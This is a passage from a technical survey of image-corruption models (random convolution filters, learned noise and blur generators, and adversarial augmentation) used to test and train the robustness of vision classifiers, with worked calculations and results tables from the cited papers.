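The terms with $j\ne l$ vanish because the entries are independent with mean 0. The last step works because a shift with wrap-around only rearranges the pixels. Other ways of filling the border affect only the pixels near the edge.

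For $K=3$, $\sigma_\omega=0.05$ and an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, the root-mean-square change per pixel is 3 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.075. Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.075$, slightly weaker than the weakest noise in ImageNet-C, changes the image by the same amount.

The noise affects all frequencies equally, whereas the filter multiplies each wave in the picture by 1 plus a random number of typical size $K\sigma_\omega=0.15$. The filter therefore makes the largest changes to the strongest waves, which in a photograph have low frequencies, and it adds no new waves.

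### Brightness and the sum of the weights

An image's lowest-frequency component is its average brightness. The filter multiplies a uniform grey by the sum of the filter's weights. This sum has mean 1 and standard deviation $K\sigma_\omega$, or 0.15 in the example. Half of these filters change a grey of 0.5 by less than 0.05, but one in twenty changes it by about 0.15 or more.

If a photograph has a mean pixel value of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.22, its root mean square is 0.5. A shift in average brightness then accounts for 0.45² / 0.5², or 81%, of the expected squared change. A test with these kernels would largely measure sensitivity to brightness, the ImageNet-C corruption on which ResNet-50 makes the fewest errors.

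To keep the brightness constant, a program can subtract the average of the entries of $\omega'$ from each of them, so that the whole kernel adds up to 1. This gives the entries a small negative correlation. If $b$ is the kernel that averages a $K\times K$ square, the expected squared change becomes

$$K^2\sigma_\omega^2\big(\|x\|^2-\|b*x\|^2\big).$$

Only detail that a $K\times K$ average would weaken now contributes to the change. If averaging over 3 × 3 pixels keeps 95% of the variance in the photograph above, the typical change falls from 0.075 to about 0.007. Returning it to 0.075 would take a $\sigma_\omega$ of about 0.5, which would put the individual weights far from those of $\delta$. Dividing the kernel by its sum also preserves brightness, but it fails when the sum is close to 0.

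### The published strength

Modas and colleagues give $K=3$ and a maximum $\sigma_\omega$ of 4, and draw the strength uniformly between 0 and that maximum. By the formula above, the typical change at full strength is 3 × 4 × 0.5 = 6, on a scale where white is 1. At that strength, the sum of the weights has a standard deviation of 12, so a mid-grey area would fall between black and white only about 7% of the time.

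These filters are far from the identity. But Modas and colleagues chose the maximum by eye to keep the content of the image recognisable, so their program probably scales the filter in a way the paper does not describe.

The image augmentation library Albumentations includes a version of the same filter, *StochasticConvolution*, which divides the random entries by $K$. The expected squared change is then $s^2\|x\|^2$ for a strength $s$, regardless of kernel width. Its default strengths range from 0 to 1, and its worked example uses 0.05 to 0.25. Dividing by $K$ would not by itself explain PRIME's figure, since a strength of 4 would still change a typical pixel by 2. The library does not fix the sum of the weights, so its filters also change brightness.

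Anyone who reuses the published value of 4 should therefore measure how much it changes an image in their own program. The exact value seems to matter less in training than in a test, where $\sigma_\omega$ is the severity and an error in it makes the result hard to interpret. When Modas and colleagues multiplied all of PRIME's strengths in training by a common factor of up to 100, accuracy on corrupted images peaked near a factor of 1 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and near 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Stronger settings reduced accuracy only slightly.

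### Warps, colour curves and mixing

PRIME's warp moves each point of the picture by a small random displacement that varies smoothly and is zero at the border. Its colour change adds a sum of sine waves to each pixel value:

$$x+\sum_n\beta_n\sin(\pi n x),$$

with random coefficients $\beta_n$ for each colour channel. On ImageNet, $n$ goes up to about 500, and the program uses 20 consecutive values at a time.

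With $n$ this large, almost equal pixel values can change by very different amounts. At $n=128$, two values one grey level (1/255) apart are a quarter of a cycle apart on the sine wave, so a smooth sky can turn speckled. At the maximum strength of 0.05, twenty such waves add up to a typical change of $\sqrt{20\times0.05^2/2}$, or about 0.16, which lies between the second and third noise strengths of ImageNet-C.

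To produce one training image, PRIME combines these changes as follows:

1. It makes three copies of the original.
2. It passes each copy through three steps. At each step it picks at random a filter, a warp, a colour change or no change, with a random strength.
3. It draws four random weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the original and the three copies.

Each copy has a probability of $1-(3/4)^3$, or 58%, of passing through at least one filter. The original has an average weight of one quarter, which keeps the averaged image closer to it. If each copy had received a single filter of equal strength, the difference between the averaged image and the original would be about 55% as long as the difference made by one filter, because each squared weight averages 0.1 and $\sqrt{3\times0.1}=0.55$.

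Modas and colleagues say that Gaussian noise would fit into PRIME as another kind of change, and that it is also the maximum-entropy choice. They say they left it out because most corruption benchmarks do not allow additive perturbations in training.

Someone building a test has no such reason to omit it. Applying PRIME's filter and then adding Gaussian noise gives the convolution-plus-noise model with the random kernel $k=\delta+\omega'$.

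### What the filters contribute

PRIME lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 57.5 and raised its accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to 77.0%. Two earlier methods lowered the mCE less. AugMix, which averages chains of simple edits, reached 65.3, and DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through a network with disturbed weights, reached 60.4. PRIME's benefit grew with the severity of the corruption. It raised accuracy by 8 points at severity 1 and by 20 points at severity 5, from 18.0% to 37.6%.

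To find out which changes were responsible, Modas and colleagues trained the smaller ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 with different parts of PRIME. They tested each version on the same 100 classes under the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Changes used in training | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 27.3 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 88.0 |
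| Filters | 64.1 | 60.7 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 87.3 |
| Warps | 53.8 | 30.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 87.0 |
| Colour | 59.9 | 67.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 67.1 | 86.9 |
| Warps and colour | 63.3 | 74.7 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 67.8 | 86.2 |
| All three | 68.8 | 78.8 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 87.1 |

Filters alone raised overall accuracy by 14.4 points, more than either of the other changes. Their largest effect by far was on noise, where accuracy more than doubled even though the training images contained no added noise.

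Modas and colleagues nevertheless write that the filters mainly help against blur, weather and digital corruptions. That description fits better when the filters are combined with the other two changes. They then add 9.8 points on weather and 7.0 on digital corruptions, but only 4.1 on noise, because the colour changes already provide most of the gain there.

The gain on blur is surprisingly small for a method based on convolution. Filters alone add 6.8 points, slightly less than warps do, and adding them to warps and colour gains another 0.9. The likely reason is that a random 3 × 3 kernel with weights of both signs rarely resembles the wide, smooth kernels of defocus or motion. The table gives no range over repeated training runs, so the 0.9 difference could be chance.

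### Whether mixing explains the gain on noise

Modas and colleagues attribute much of the improvement on particular corruptions to mixing, the averaging in step 3. In their examples, the averaged images resemble the test corruptions. Averaged warped copies look like zoom blur, averaged recoloured copies look like noise, and averaged filtered copies look like changes of brightness or contrast.

This is plausible for warps, since averaging several slightly displaced copies of an image blurs it. Mixing is not essential for colour, because the sine waves can produce speckle before any averaging.

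For filters, mixing cannot explain the gain on noise. Convolution is linear, so with weights $\lambda_i$ and kernels $k_i$,

$$\lambda_0x+\sum_i\lambda_i(k_i*x)=\Big(\lambda_0\delta+\sum_i\lambda_ik_i\Big)*x.$$

The average of several filtered copies of an image is itself a filtered copy. Averaging, like a single filter, can't add speckle to a blank wall unless the program clips values along the way. Yet the network trained with filters alone went from 27.3% to 60.7% on noise.

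One possible cause is that the filters strengthen fine detail in some training images and weaken it in others. A network may then learn to rely less on fine detail, where white noise is strongest relative to the picture. Clipping is another possible cause. If the filters are as strong as the published $\sigma_\omega$ implies, they magnify the faint grain in ordinary photographs, and clipping could turn that grain into something like noise. The paper does not test either idea.

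It also omits the most direct test of mixing, which is to train a network without it. Modas and colleagues instead measured how close PRIME's images come to the test corruptions in the internal representation of another network. The average distance, in thousandths, was 25.4 for clean images, 10.6 for PRIME without mixing and 7.7 with it. About 84% of the reduction came from the changes themselves rather than from mixing.

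### RandConv: random kernels without the identity

A year earlier, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, had trained networks on images filtered with entirely random kernels. Their method, RandConv, picks a kernel width $k$ of 1, 3, 5 or 7. Each output value is a weighted sum of the $3k^2$ values in a $k \times k$ patch across all three input colours. The weights have mean 0 and variance $1/(3k^2)$, so if the input values have a mean square of 1, the output values do too, on average.

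This changes colours completely, so grass might turn purple. With $k=1$ it changes nothing else, because every pixel keeps its place. Wider kernels also scramble any texture finer than the kernel.

Larger shapes usually survive because patches that look alike in the original also look alike in the output. Xu and colleagues quantify this by comparing the difference between two patches before and after the convolution. Let $r$ be the length of the difference after the convolution divided by its length before, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the weights. The new difference has one independent, normally distributed component for each of the three output colours, so $r^2/s^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If $r$ were the same for every pair of patches, the convolution would preserve all relative differences.

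The ratio $r$ varies considerably. For 1,000 patches and $s=1$, the theorem of Xu and colleagues bounds $r$ between 0.01 and 5.8, and each bound holds at least 90% of the time. In their simulation on real images, the middle 80% of the ratios lay between 0.56 and 2.87. Most outlines therefore stay visible, though two neighbouring areas can end up with nearly the same colour.

A variant of RandConv averages the filtered image with the original image $x$, giving the original a random weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For a given $\alpha$, the expected squared change is $2(1-\alpha)^2\|x\|^2$. At $\alpha=0.9$, the root-mean-square change is 14% of the image's norm, about the same as for PRIME's filter with $K=3$ and $\sigma_\omega=0.05$. Only one draw in ten has a weight of 0.9 or more and is therefore at least this close to the identity.

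Xu and colleagues first trained a small network on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They tested it on four other collections of digits and on MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions to MNIST. The rows below with random kernels are for the version without averaging, which left half of the training images unchanged.

| Training | Four other digit collections (%) | MNIST-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
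| Ordinary | 53.5 | 88.2 |
| Random colours only ($k=1$) | 70.6 | 88.7 |
| Kernels up to 7 × 7, with a consistency term | 72.0 | 90.9 |

The consistency term, added to the training objective, rewards the network for giving similar answers to differently filtered copies of an image. Random colours brought nearly all of the benefit on new digit datasets but made hardly any difference on corrupted images, where the wider kernels and the consistency term helped more.

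On ImageNet, RandConv made networks better at recognising drawings and worse at recognising photographs. Training a ResNet-18 with the averaging variant raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches, from 20.2% to 30.7%. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, rose from 33.1% to 35.8%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs of those classes fell from 88.2% to 72.7%.

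The gap between photographs and renditions narrowed by 18 points, but 15 of those points came from worse performance on photographs. Results on both sets were better without averaging, at 37.4% and 83.7%. This is odd, because Xu and colleagues introduced averaging to protect performance on images similar to the training data.

They also used test images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another. The share of AlexNet's decisions that followed the outline rose from 25% to 48% without averaging and to 55% with it. This shift fits the losses on photographs, where texture is often a useful clue.

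### Noise2Net: random networks around the identity

In PRIME and RandConv, the random filter is a single linear operation. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, replaced it with a random neural network. Their Noise2Net, a variant of DeepAugment, passes the image through four blocks, each of which computes

$$x+\varepsilon f(x).$$

Here $f$ is a small, untrained network with random weights, and $\varepsilon$ is a random strength between 0.375 and 0.75. The program draws new weights for each image in every training batch.

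In Noise2Net, $f$ contains several convolutions with nonlinear steps between them, so the network can create waves that are absent from the original and treat bright and dark areas differently, neither of which a filter can do. If $f$ were a plain convolution with kernel $\theta$, each block would be a convolution with $\delta+\varepsilon\theta$, the same form as PRIME's filter.

| Method | Colour | Texture | Shape |
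|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME's filter, at low strength | Brightness varies with the sum of the weights; hue also varies if each channel has its own filter | Fine detail becomes stronger or weaker | Outlines stay in place to within about a pixel |
| RandConv | Colours are random | Detail finer than the kernel is scrambled | Large outlines usually survive |
| Noise2Net | Colours shift at random | New patterns appear that depend on the picture | The copy of $x$ in each block helps to keep outlines |

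Noise2Net lowered the error of a ResNet-50 from 63.9% to 57.6% on ImageNet-R, and from 7.9% to 7.2% on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues obtained an error of 57.8% on ImageNet-R with standard DeepAugment, which distorts images using two trained networks. Training the distorting networks therefore brought no advantage on this test.

PRIME's error on ImageNet-R was also 57.8%, from a nearly identical starting point. The training schedules may have differed, so the match is partly luck, but it doesn't suggest that a random network is a better source of variety than PRIME's simpler changes. Hendrycks and colleagues give no ImageNet-C score for Noise2Net, so its effect on robustness to noise and blur is unknown.

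All of these results date from 2020 and 2021, and the ImageNet networks were AlexNets and ResNets trained on ImageNet alone, so the size of the gains may not carry over to newer models. The mathematics of the filters still applies, and it makes PRIME's filter better suited to testing. The filter's frequency response fully describes its effect on an image before clipping, so a researcher can check which frequencies a given kernel changed before asking why the classifier failed. Noise2Net has no frequency response, because its effect on one wave depends on the rest of the image.

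## Learning the noise or the filter

Researchers can learn a corruption model from example images or from the classifier being tested, whereas a filter drawn at random depends on neither. Some fit the model to example images so that it reproduces their blur or fog. Accuracy under the fitted model then estimates how a classifier will do on similar images. Others search for the noise or distortion that does the most damage to a given classifier. In that case, accuracy measures how the classifier does under the most harmful changes the corruption model can make, even if those changes are rare in practice.

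### Learning corruptions from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, train a generator $g$ on pairs of images, each containing a clean image $x$ and a corrupted copy $\tilde x$. The generator takes $x$ and a list of numbers $z$, called the latent code, and returns a corrupted image $g(z,x)$. Different codes produce different corruptions, and nobody has to write down a formula for them.

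The generator is one of three networks in a conditional variational autoencoder, or CVAE. An encoder looks at both images of a pair and returns a normal distribution $q(z\,|\,\tilde x,x)$ over the codes that could explain the corruption. A prior network looks only at $x$ and returns a distribution $p(z\,|\,x)$ of codes to expect for that image. Training adjusts all three networks to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{q(z|\tilde x,x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x\,|\,z,x)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\,|\,\tilde x,x)\,\|\,p(z\,|\,x)\big).$$

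The generator's output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, so the first term equals the average of $-\tfrac12\|\tilde x-g(z,x)\|^2$ plus a constant, which rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. Without it, the encoder could give every training pair an isolated code, and the generator might produce nonsense from the codes in between.

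After training, Wong and Kolter keep only the codes within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ of the prior's centre. If $\mu(x)$ and $s(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation that the prior network returns, the learned set of corrupted images is

$$S(x)=\{\,g(\mu(x)+s(x)\,u,\;x):\ \|u\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

The value of $\varepsilon$ is the smallest that includes the encoder's mean code for every pair in a validation set. A program can then draw $u$ at random or search for the $u$ that most increases a classifier's error.

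They tried this on CIFAR-10 with 12 of the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types at severity 5, leaving out the three types of noise. The radius was 28. The best match in the set differed from the true corrupted image by a mean squared error of 0.005, or typically 0.07 per pixel value on a scale where white is 1. The farthest image in the set differed by 0.17, or about 0.41 per pixel value.

The larger figure is not necessarily a fault, since the set contains both foggy and pixelated versions of a photograph, which are bound to be far apart. But the figure would also be large if the set contained images that no fog or lens produces, so its size doesn't rule out such images.

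Wong and Kolter then trained classifiers on the learned corruptions. The table gives their accuracies in per cent. The three new corruptions are Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The last two columns show accuracy when an attacker searches the learned set within a given radius. Half of the codes for real corruptions lie within a radius of 3.9, and three quarters lie within 10.2.

| Training images | Clean | 12 known corruptions | 3 new corruptions | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
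|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| The corrupted images themselves | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random draws from the CVAE | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Worst cases from the CVAE | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Wong and Kolter report a gain of 3 to 5 points over training directly on the corrupted images, which matches the first three columns after rounding. Training on random draws gives nearly all of this gain, so the search for worst cases is not the cause. One possible cause is that the CVAE also produces mixtures and intermediate strengths, whereas the corrupted images are all at severity 5. The higher accuracy on clean images fits this explanation. An unfair learning rate is unlikely to be the cause, because Wong and Kolter tuned the rate for direct training.

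The CVAE's advantage over direct training is larger under attack, but the paper's text overstates it. The text compares 66% for the CVAE at radius 3.9 with 17.8% for direct training, while the table lists 37.2% for direct training at that radius.

The gain in ordinary accuracy did not recur with real photographs. Wong and Kolter fitted another CVAE to photographs of about a thousand scenes, each taken under 25 kinds of lighting, and trained networks to label every pixel by material. Networks trained on the photographs themselves reached 45.2% accuracy under varied lighting, compared with 41.5% for those trained on random draws from the CVAE and 41.7% for those trained on its worst cases. The CVAE helped only against a worst-case search, where it raised accuracy at the full radius from 27.1% to 35.4%.

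### Learning blur kernels without pairs

The CVAE's generator is not a convolution, so it has no frequency response to inspect. Kaneko and Harada instead learn convolution kernels, and their method needs only blurred photographs, without clean versions of the same images.

They use a generative adversarial network, in which generators produce images and a discriminator learns to tell these from real ones. An image generator makes a picture $x_g$, a kernel generator makes a kernel $k_g$, and the program convolves the two. If $D(y)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $y$ is a real photograph, the training objective is

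$$\mathbb E_{y}\big[\log D(y)\big]+\mathbb E_{x_g,k_g}\big[\log\big(1-D(k_g*x_g)\big)\big].$$

The discriminator is trained to increase this quantity and the two generators are trained to decrease it. In the ideal case, the generated blurred images end up with the same distribution as the real ones.

Even then, the kernel may be wrong. Convolving (0.5, 0.5) with itself gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). Sharp pictures blurred with (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) are therefore identical to pictures already softened with (0.5, 0.5) and then blurred with it again. The discriminator receives only the final result, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

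This is why Kaneko and Harada blend the generated kernel with the identity kernel, entry by entry. The kernel generator learns the mask $m$ of mixing weights along with a candidate kernel $\hat k$:

$$k_g=m\cdot\hat k+(1-m)\cdot\delta.$$

When no blur is needed to match the data, the generator can set the mask to 0 and leave the picture unchanged. The mask discourages needless blur but doesn't determine how strong the blur should be, so both solutions in the example above remain possible. The full model, which also learns the noise and the JPEG quality, adds a training term that keeps the picture similar before and after blurring, to a degree that depends on the blur's strength.

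Kaneko and Harada aimed to produce clean images, and the kernels are a by-product. Before using such kernels to test a classifier, a researcher should compare them with a point spread function measured on the camera in question.

### A learned blur inside a formal proof

Learning can be useful even when the blur is already known. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) concerns an infrared wildfire detector for aircraft. A new fire seen from far away covers less than one pixel, so its shape on the sensor is essentially the point spread function, which varies slightly between sensors. The manufacturer supplies a function that takes the fire's position within the pixel and the width of the blur, and returns the share of the fire's energy that falls on each pixel of a 5 × 5 patch.

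Refaeli and colleagues wanted to prove that the detector raises the alarm for every position, blur width and brightness in a specified range. A verification program can do this by analyzing whole ranges of inputs at once, but it supports only the standard operations of neural networks, and the manufacturer's function uses others. They therefore trained a small network $B$, with four inputs and 25 outputs, to imitate the function. Its training and validation errors were below the sensor's noise level.

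They placed $B$ in front of the detector $f$. If $E_b$ is the step that adds the 5 × 5 patch to a recorded background $b$, and $\tau$ is the alarm threshold, the property to prove is

$$f\big(E_b(B(p))\big)\ge\tau\quad\text{for every }p\text{ in the range,}$$

where $p$ contains the two position coordinates, the blur width and the brightness. Each background requires its own proof.

With a limit of four hours per background, the program proved the property for 548 backgrounds, found a counterexample for 212 and ran out of time on 1,251. (These total 2,011, although the paper's description of the set-up gives 1,698.) Finding a counterexample took 44 seconds on average, and completing a proof took more than two hours. The program also checked a simpler property, that a brighter fire should never get a lower score than the original. When only the fire's brightness varied, it settled all 2,011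 cases of this property within five minutes each.

The proofs apply to the imitated blur and may not hold for the manufacturer's function. The blur network had low errors on a validation sample, but its error could be larger elsewhere in the range, and Refaeli and colleagues have not yet verified the network itself. Counterexamples are less of a problem, because an engineer can put the same four numbers into the manufacturer's function and see whether the detector still fails.

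### Gaussian noise at the right strength

Plain Gaussian noise is a strong baseline for a search for harmful noise. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. Of the values of $\sigma$ they tried, about 0.5 worked best, which is stronger than the strongest noise in ImageNet-C. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 49.4% over all 15 corruptions, and from 42.3% to 47.1% over the 12 that are not noise.

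Earlier attempts to train with noise had found little or no benefit on other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues think those attempts used the wrong noise strength, since a network trained on very strong noise adapts to that noise alone, and very weak noise hardly changes the training images. The training procedure may matter too. In 2019, Ford and colleagues trained another network, InceptionV3, from scratch with a random noise strength for each image, and its accuracy rose only from 38.8% to 42.7%. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an InceptionV3 with their own method and raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.2%.

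The benefit depended on the type of corruption. Accuracy rose from 27% to 38% on glass blur and from 45% to 55% on pixelation, but it fell from 46% to 44% on fog and stayed at 39% on low-contrast images.

### Training against learned noise

Adversarial Noise Training replaces the Gaussian distribution with one that a second network learns. Rusak and colleagues train this noise generator $g_\phi$ to raise the classifier's loss and the classifier $f_\theta$ to lower it:

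$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \mathbb E_{x,y}\,\mathbb E_{z}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon(x+g_\phi(z))),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $z$ is Gaussian noise, $L$ is the classification loss, and $\mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon$ scales the added noise to length $\varepsilon$ while keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. The training works as follows:

1. The generator receives Gaussian noise and passes it through four layers of 1 × 1 convolutions. A shortcut carries the input straight to the output. The layers' weights start close to zero, so at first the output is also Gaussian noise.
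2. The program scales the output to a length of 135, the average length of Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.5$ after clipping. Without this limit, the generator could simply bury the picture in noise.
3. The generator and the classifier take turns. The generator learns noise that causes more mistakes, and the classifier then learns from images with that noise.
4. Half of each batch consists of clean images. Another 30% get noise from the current generator, and 20% get noise from saved earlier versions, so that the classifier does not forget noise it has already learned to handle.
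5. Three times per pass through the training data, a new generator starts from scratch against the current classifier, because an old one can get stuck on noise that no longer works.

A 1 × 1 convolution never mixes neighbouring pixels, so the noise at each pixel is independent of the noise elsewhere. The generator can change the shape of the distribution, for example by making large values more common, but it cannot produce streaks or blobs. Changing this shape is enough to make the noise much more harmful. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified half of the test images when learned noise had a length of 16.2, compared with 39.0 for Gaussian noise. After training with Gaussian noise, newly learned noise had to reach a length of 31.8 to have the same effect, and after Adversarial Noise Training it had to reach 95.4.

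Another version of the generator has 3 × 3 kernels in one layer, which makes the noise at nearby pixels correlated, as blurring the noise would. Rusak and colleagues chose it to imitate local patterns such as snowflakes. Because this generator has more ways to fool the classifier, they reduced the length limit to 70.

The last column of the table excludes the noise group, so it better shows whether the training helps with other corruptions. All figures are ResNet-50 accuracies in per cent.

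| Training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | 12 corruptions without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, the five ImageNet-C strengths | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.5$ | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Learned noise, 1 × 1 | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| Learned noise, 1 × 1, without earlier generators | 75.7 | 48.9 | 46.5 |
| Learned noise, 3 × 3 | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |

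Without the noise group, the 1 × 1 version was only 0.6 points better than well-tuned Gaussian noise, and the 3 × 3 version was no better. Correlated noise reached 39% accuracy on snow, compared with 36% for the 1 × 1 version and 35% for Gaussian noise, but it did worse on defocus, motion and zoom blur.

Even the 0.6-point gain over plain Gaussian noise may be due to tuning. When Rusak and colleagues tried 1 × 1 generators of five sizes, accuracy without the noise group ranged from 46.6% to 47.7%. The standard size did best, and two of the others fell below the 47.1% reached with Gaussian noise. On MNIST-C, learned and Gaussian noise both reached 92.4%.

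Their best overall result came from combining 3 × 3 noise with stylised images, which are training photographs redrawn in the style of paintings. This combination reached 52.6% on all corruptions and 50.6% when the noise corruptions were excluded. Gaussian noise combined with stylised images reached about 50.5% on the same non-noise corruptions, calculated from the rounded score for each. Gaussian noise of a well-chosen strength therefore gives nearly all of the benefit on corruptions other than noise, and it doesn't require a second network.

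### Changing the weights of image-to-image networks

An image-to-image network, which takes a picture and returns a picture, can blur an image and shift its colours when its weights are perturbed, whereas adding noise to the image can do neither.

DeepAugment, from Hendrycks and colleagues, distorts images by passing them through two networks and randomly disturbing the networks as they run. One network, CAE, compresses and reconstructs images, and the other, EDSR, enlarges them. The program applies operations from a hand-made list to randomly chosen layers. It may zero, negate, transpose or convolve some of the weights, or do the same to the signals between layers. This produces two distorted copies of the training set, and the classifier learns from these and the clean images together. Noise2Net does much the same with random networks that have no trained weights.

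AdversarialAugment replaces the list with a search. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, take a trained image-to-image network $c_\phi$ and look for the change $\Delta$ to its weights that most increases the classifier's loss:

$$\max_{\Delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\Delta}(x)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i\frac{\|\Delta_i\|_2}{\|\phi_i\|_2}\le\nu.$$

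Here $i$ numbers the layers. At $\nu=0.015$, the norm of the change to each layer's weights can be at most 1.5% of the norm of the weights themselves. A limit is essential because an unrestricted search could cancel all the weights and return a blank picture. The program takes several steps to increase the loss, returning to the permitted range whenever a step goes outside it, and then trains the classifier on the resulting picture.

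Even a small change to the weights can ruin some pictures. Calian and colleagues therefore also measure structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. If a corrupted picture scores too low, the program reduces the change.

On CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, Calian and colleagues' best combination of AdversarialAugment with other methods had an error of 7.83%, compared with 8.11% for DeepAugment and 10.90% for AugMix. These appear to be plain average errors, not ratios to AlexNet's. The gain over DeepAugment is under 0.3 points, and some of it may come from the other methods in the combination. They report clearer gains against small adversarial perturbations, as one would expect from training on worst cases.

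### Unfamiliar, unrealistic and mislabelled images

A fitted model can only be as broad as its examples. Wong and Kolter's three new corruptions came from the same blur, weather and digital groups as the training corruptions, and Gaussian blur looks much like defocus blur. Their gain on these three is therefore weak evidence of robustness to sensor noise, which they left out entirely. Fitting a CVAE to benchmark corruptions also breaks the rule against training on the test, and Wong and Kolter acknowledge that this is not the benchmark's intended use. But an engineer who can photograph the same scenes with a good lens and a bad one may need only a model of the bad lens.

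A different problem with worst-case searches is that they favour the edges of the permitted range, where examples are rare. Three quarters of the CIFAR-10 codes lie within a radius of 10.2, but the adversarial training searched out to a radius of 28. With the lighting model, the search at full radius produced shadows dark enough to hide objects. Wong and Kolter prefer a set that is too large to one that misses real corruptions.

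Reporting accuracy at several radii is more useful than reporting it at one. In the CIFAR-10 model, a radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but excludes snow, frost, fog, glass blur and elastic transformation. A failure within that radius is harder to dismiss as unrealistic than a failure at a radius of 28.

Whether a corrupted image still fits its label is the hardest thing to check automatically. Calian and colleagues prove that simplified versions of DeepAugment and AdversarialAugment learn to classify images with future corruptions correctly as the training data grow. The proof assumes that the training corruptions include every future corruption and that none of them changes the correct label. These conditions are hard to meet together, because a richer generator covers more future corruptions but is also more likely to erase the object. SSIM detects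 general damage, but an image can score well even after losing the one small mark that distinguishes two similar bird species. People should therefore inspect a sample of the worst images before counting them as classifier errors.

A plain kernel offers a much narrower search. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the classifier's loss rises with pixel $i$ of the filtered image, for one colour channel. Since that pixel equals $\sum_j k_jx_{i-j}$, the rate at which the loss rises with kernel weight $j$ is

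$$G_j=\sum_i g_i\,x_{i-j}.$$

Among small changes to $\delta$ of a fixed length, the most harmful is proportional to $G$. As with random filters, subtracting the mean of $G$ from each entry before taking the step preserves brightness. For example, $G=(0.4,-0.5,0.4)$ has mean 0.1 and becomes $(0.3,-0.6,0.3)$. Adding one sixth of this to $\delta$ gives the kernel $(0.05, 0.9, 0.05)$, a weak blur. Averaging $G$ over many images before taking the step gives one kernel that harms the classifier in general.

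Larger changes require repeated steps and a limit on the total change. A 3 × 3 kernel has only nine weights and applies them in the same way across the whole picture, so it cannot add a new object or remove one object and leave the rest. A researcher can also check the kernel for negative weights, which no lens produces.

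## Setting the strengths and running the test

Whether the kernel is fixed, random or learned, a tester still has to decide how strong the blur and noise should be, which combinations to try and how many random draws to make. For the convolution-plus-noise model, a sound test goes as follows:

1. Bring every test image to the size the classifier expects, with pixel values from 0 to 1.
2. Choose the strongest blur and the strongest noise, and a few levels of each below them.
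3. Combine every level of blur with every level of noise, including no blur and no noise.
4. For each combination, convolve the image, add the noise, clip, round to 8 bits, and only then apply the classifier's own normalisation. Give every classifier the same corrupted images.
5. Repeat with new random draws.
6. Report the accuracy for every combination before any average.

Step 3 measures the effect of each corruption alone and of both together. The benchmark in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies only one corruption at a time, on the grounds that mixtures "can entangle multiple visual factors". Including the single corruptions in the grid avoids most of that problem. With five levels of each corruption plus zero, the grid has 36 cells, which requires 1.8 million predictions on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

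The last step matters because accuracy can fall suddenly. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a small network that recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, classifies 99.6% of clean test images correctly. With additive noise, its accuracy falls from 97.1% at severity 2 to 67.3% at severity 3 and 20.2% at severity 5. An average over the five severities hides where the drop begins, which a farmer's adviser needs to know.

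### Four ways to choose the strengths

Camera measurements are the best guide for setting the strengths when the tester knows which camera will take the pictures. Photographs of a test chart give the point spread function, and photographs of grey patches give the noise at each sensitivity setting. The resulting strengths correspond to physical conditions, such as a light level, but they apply only to that camera.

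Human recognition sets an upper limit on strength, since a corruption must leave the correct label unchanged. A researcher can ask people to label corrupted images and drop the strengths at which they do much worse than on clean images. This is expensive, and few people can tell apart all the dog breeds in ImageNet. Most researchers instead choose strengths after a quick look at the images. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) picked noise strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 by "comparable perceived degradation" with their other corruptions, including Gaussian blur with widths of 0.5, 1 and 2 pixels. But two images can look equally degraded even when the object is recognizable in only one of them.

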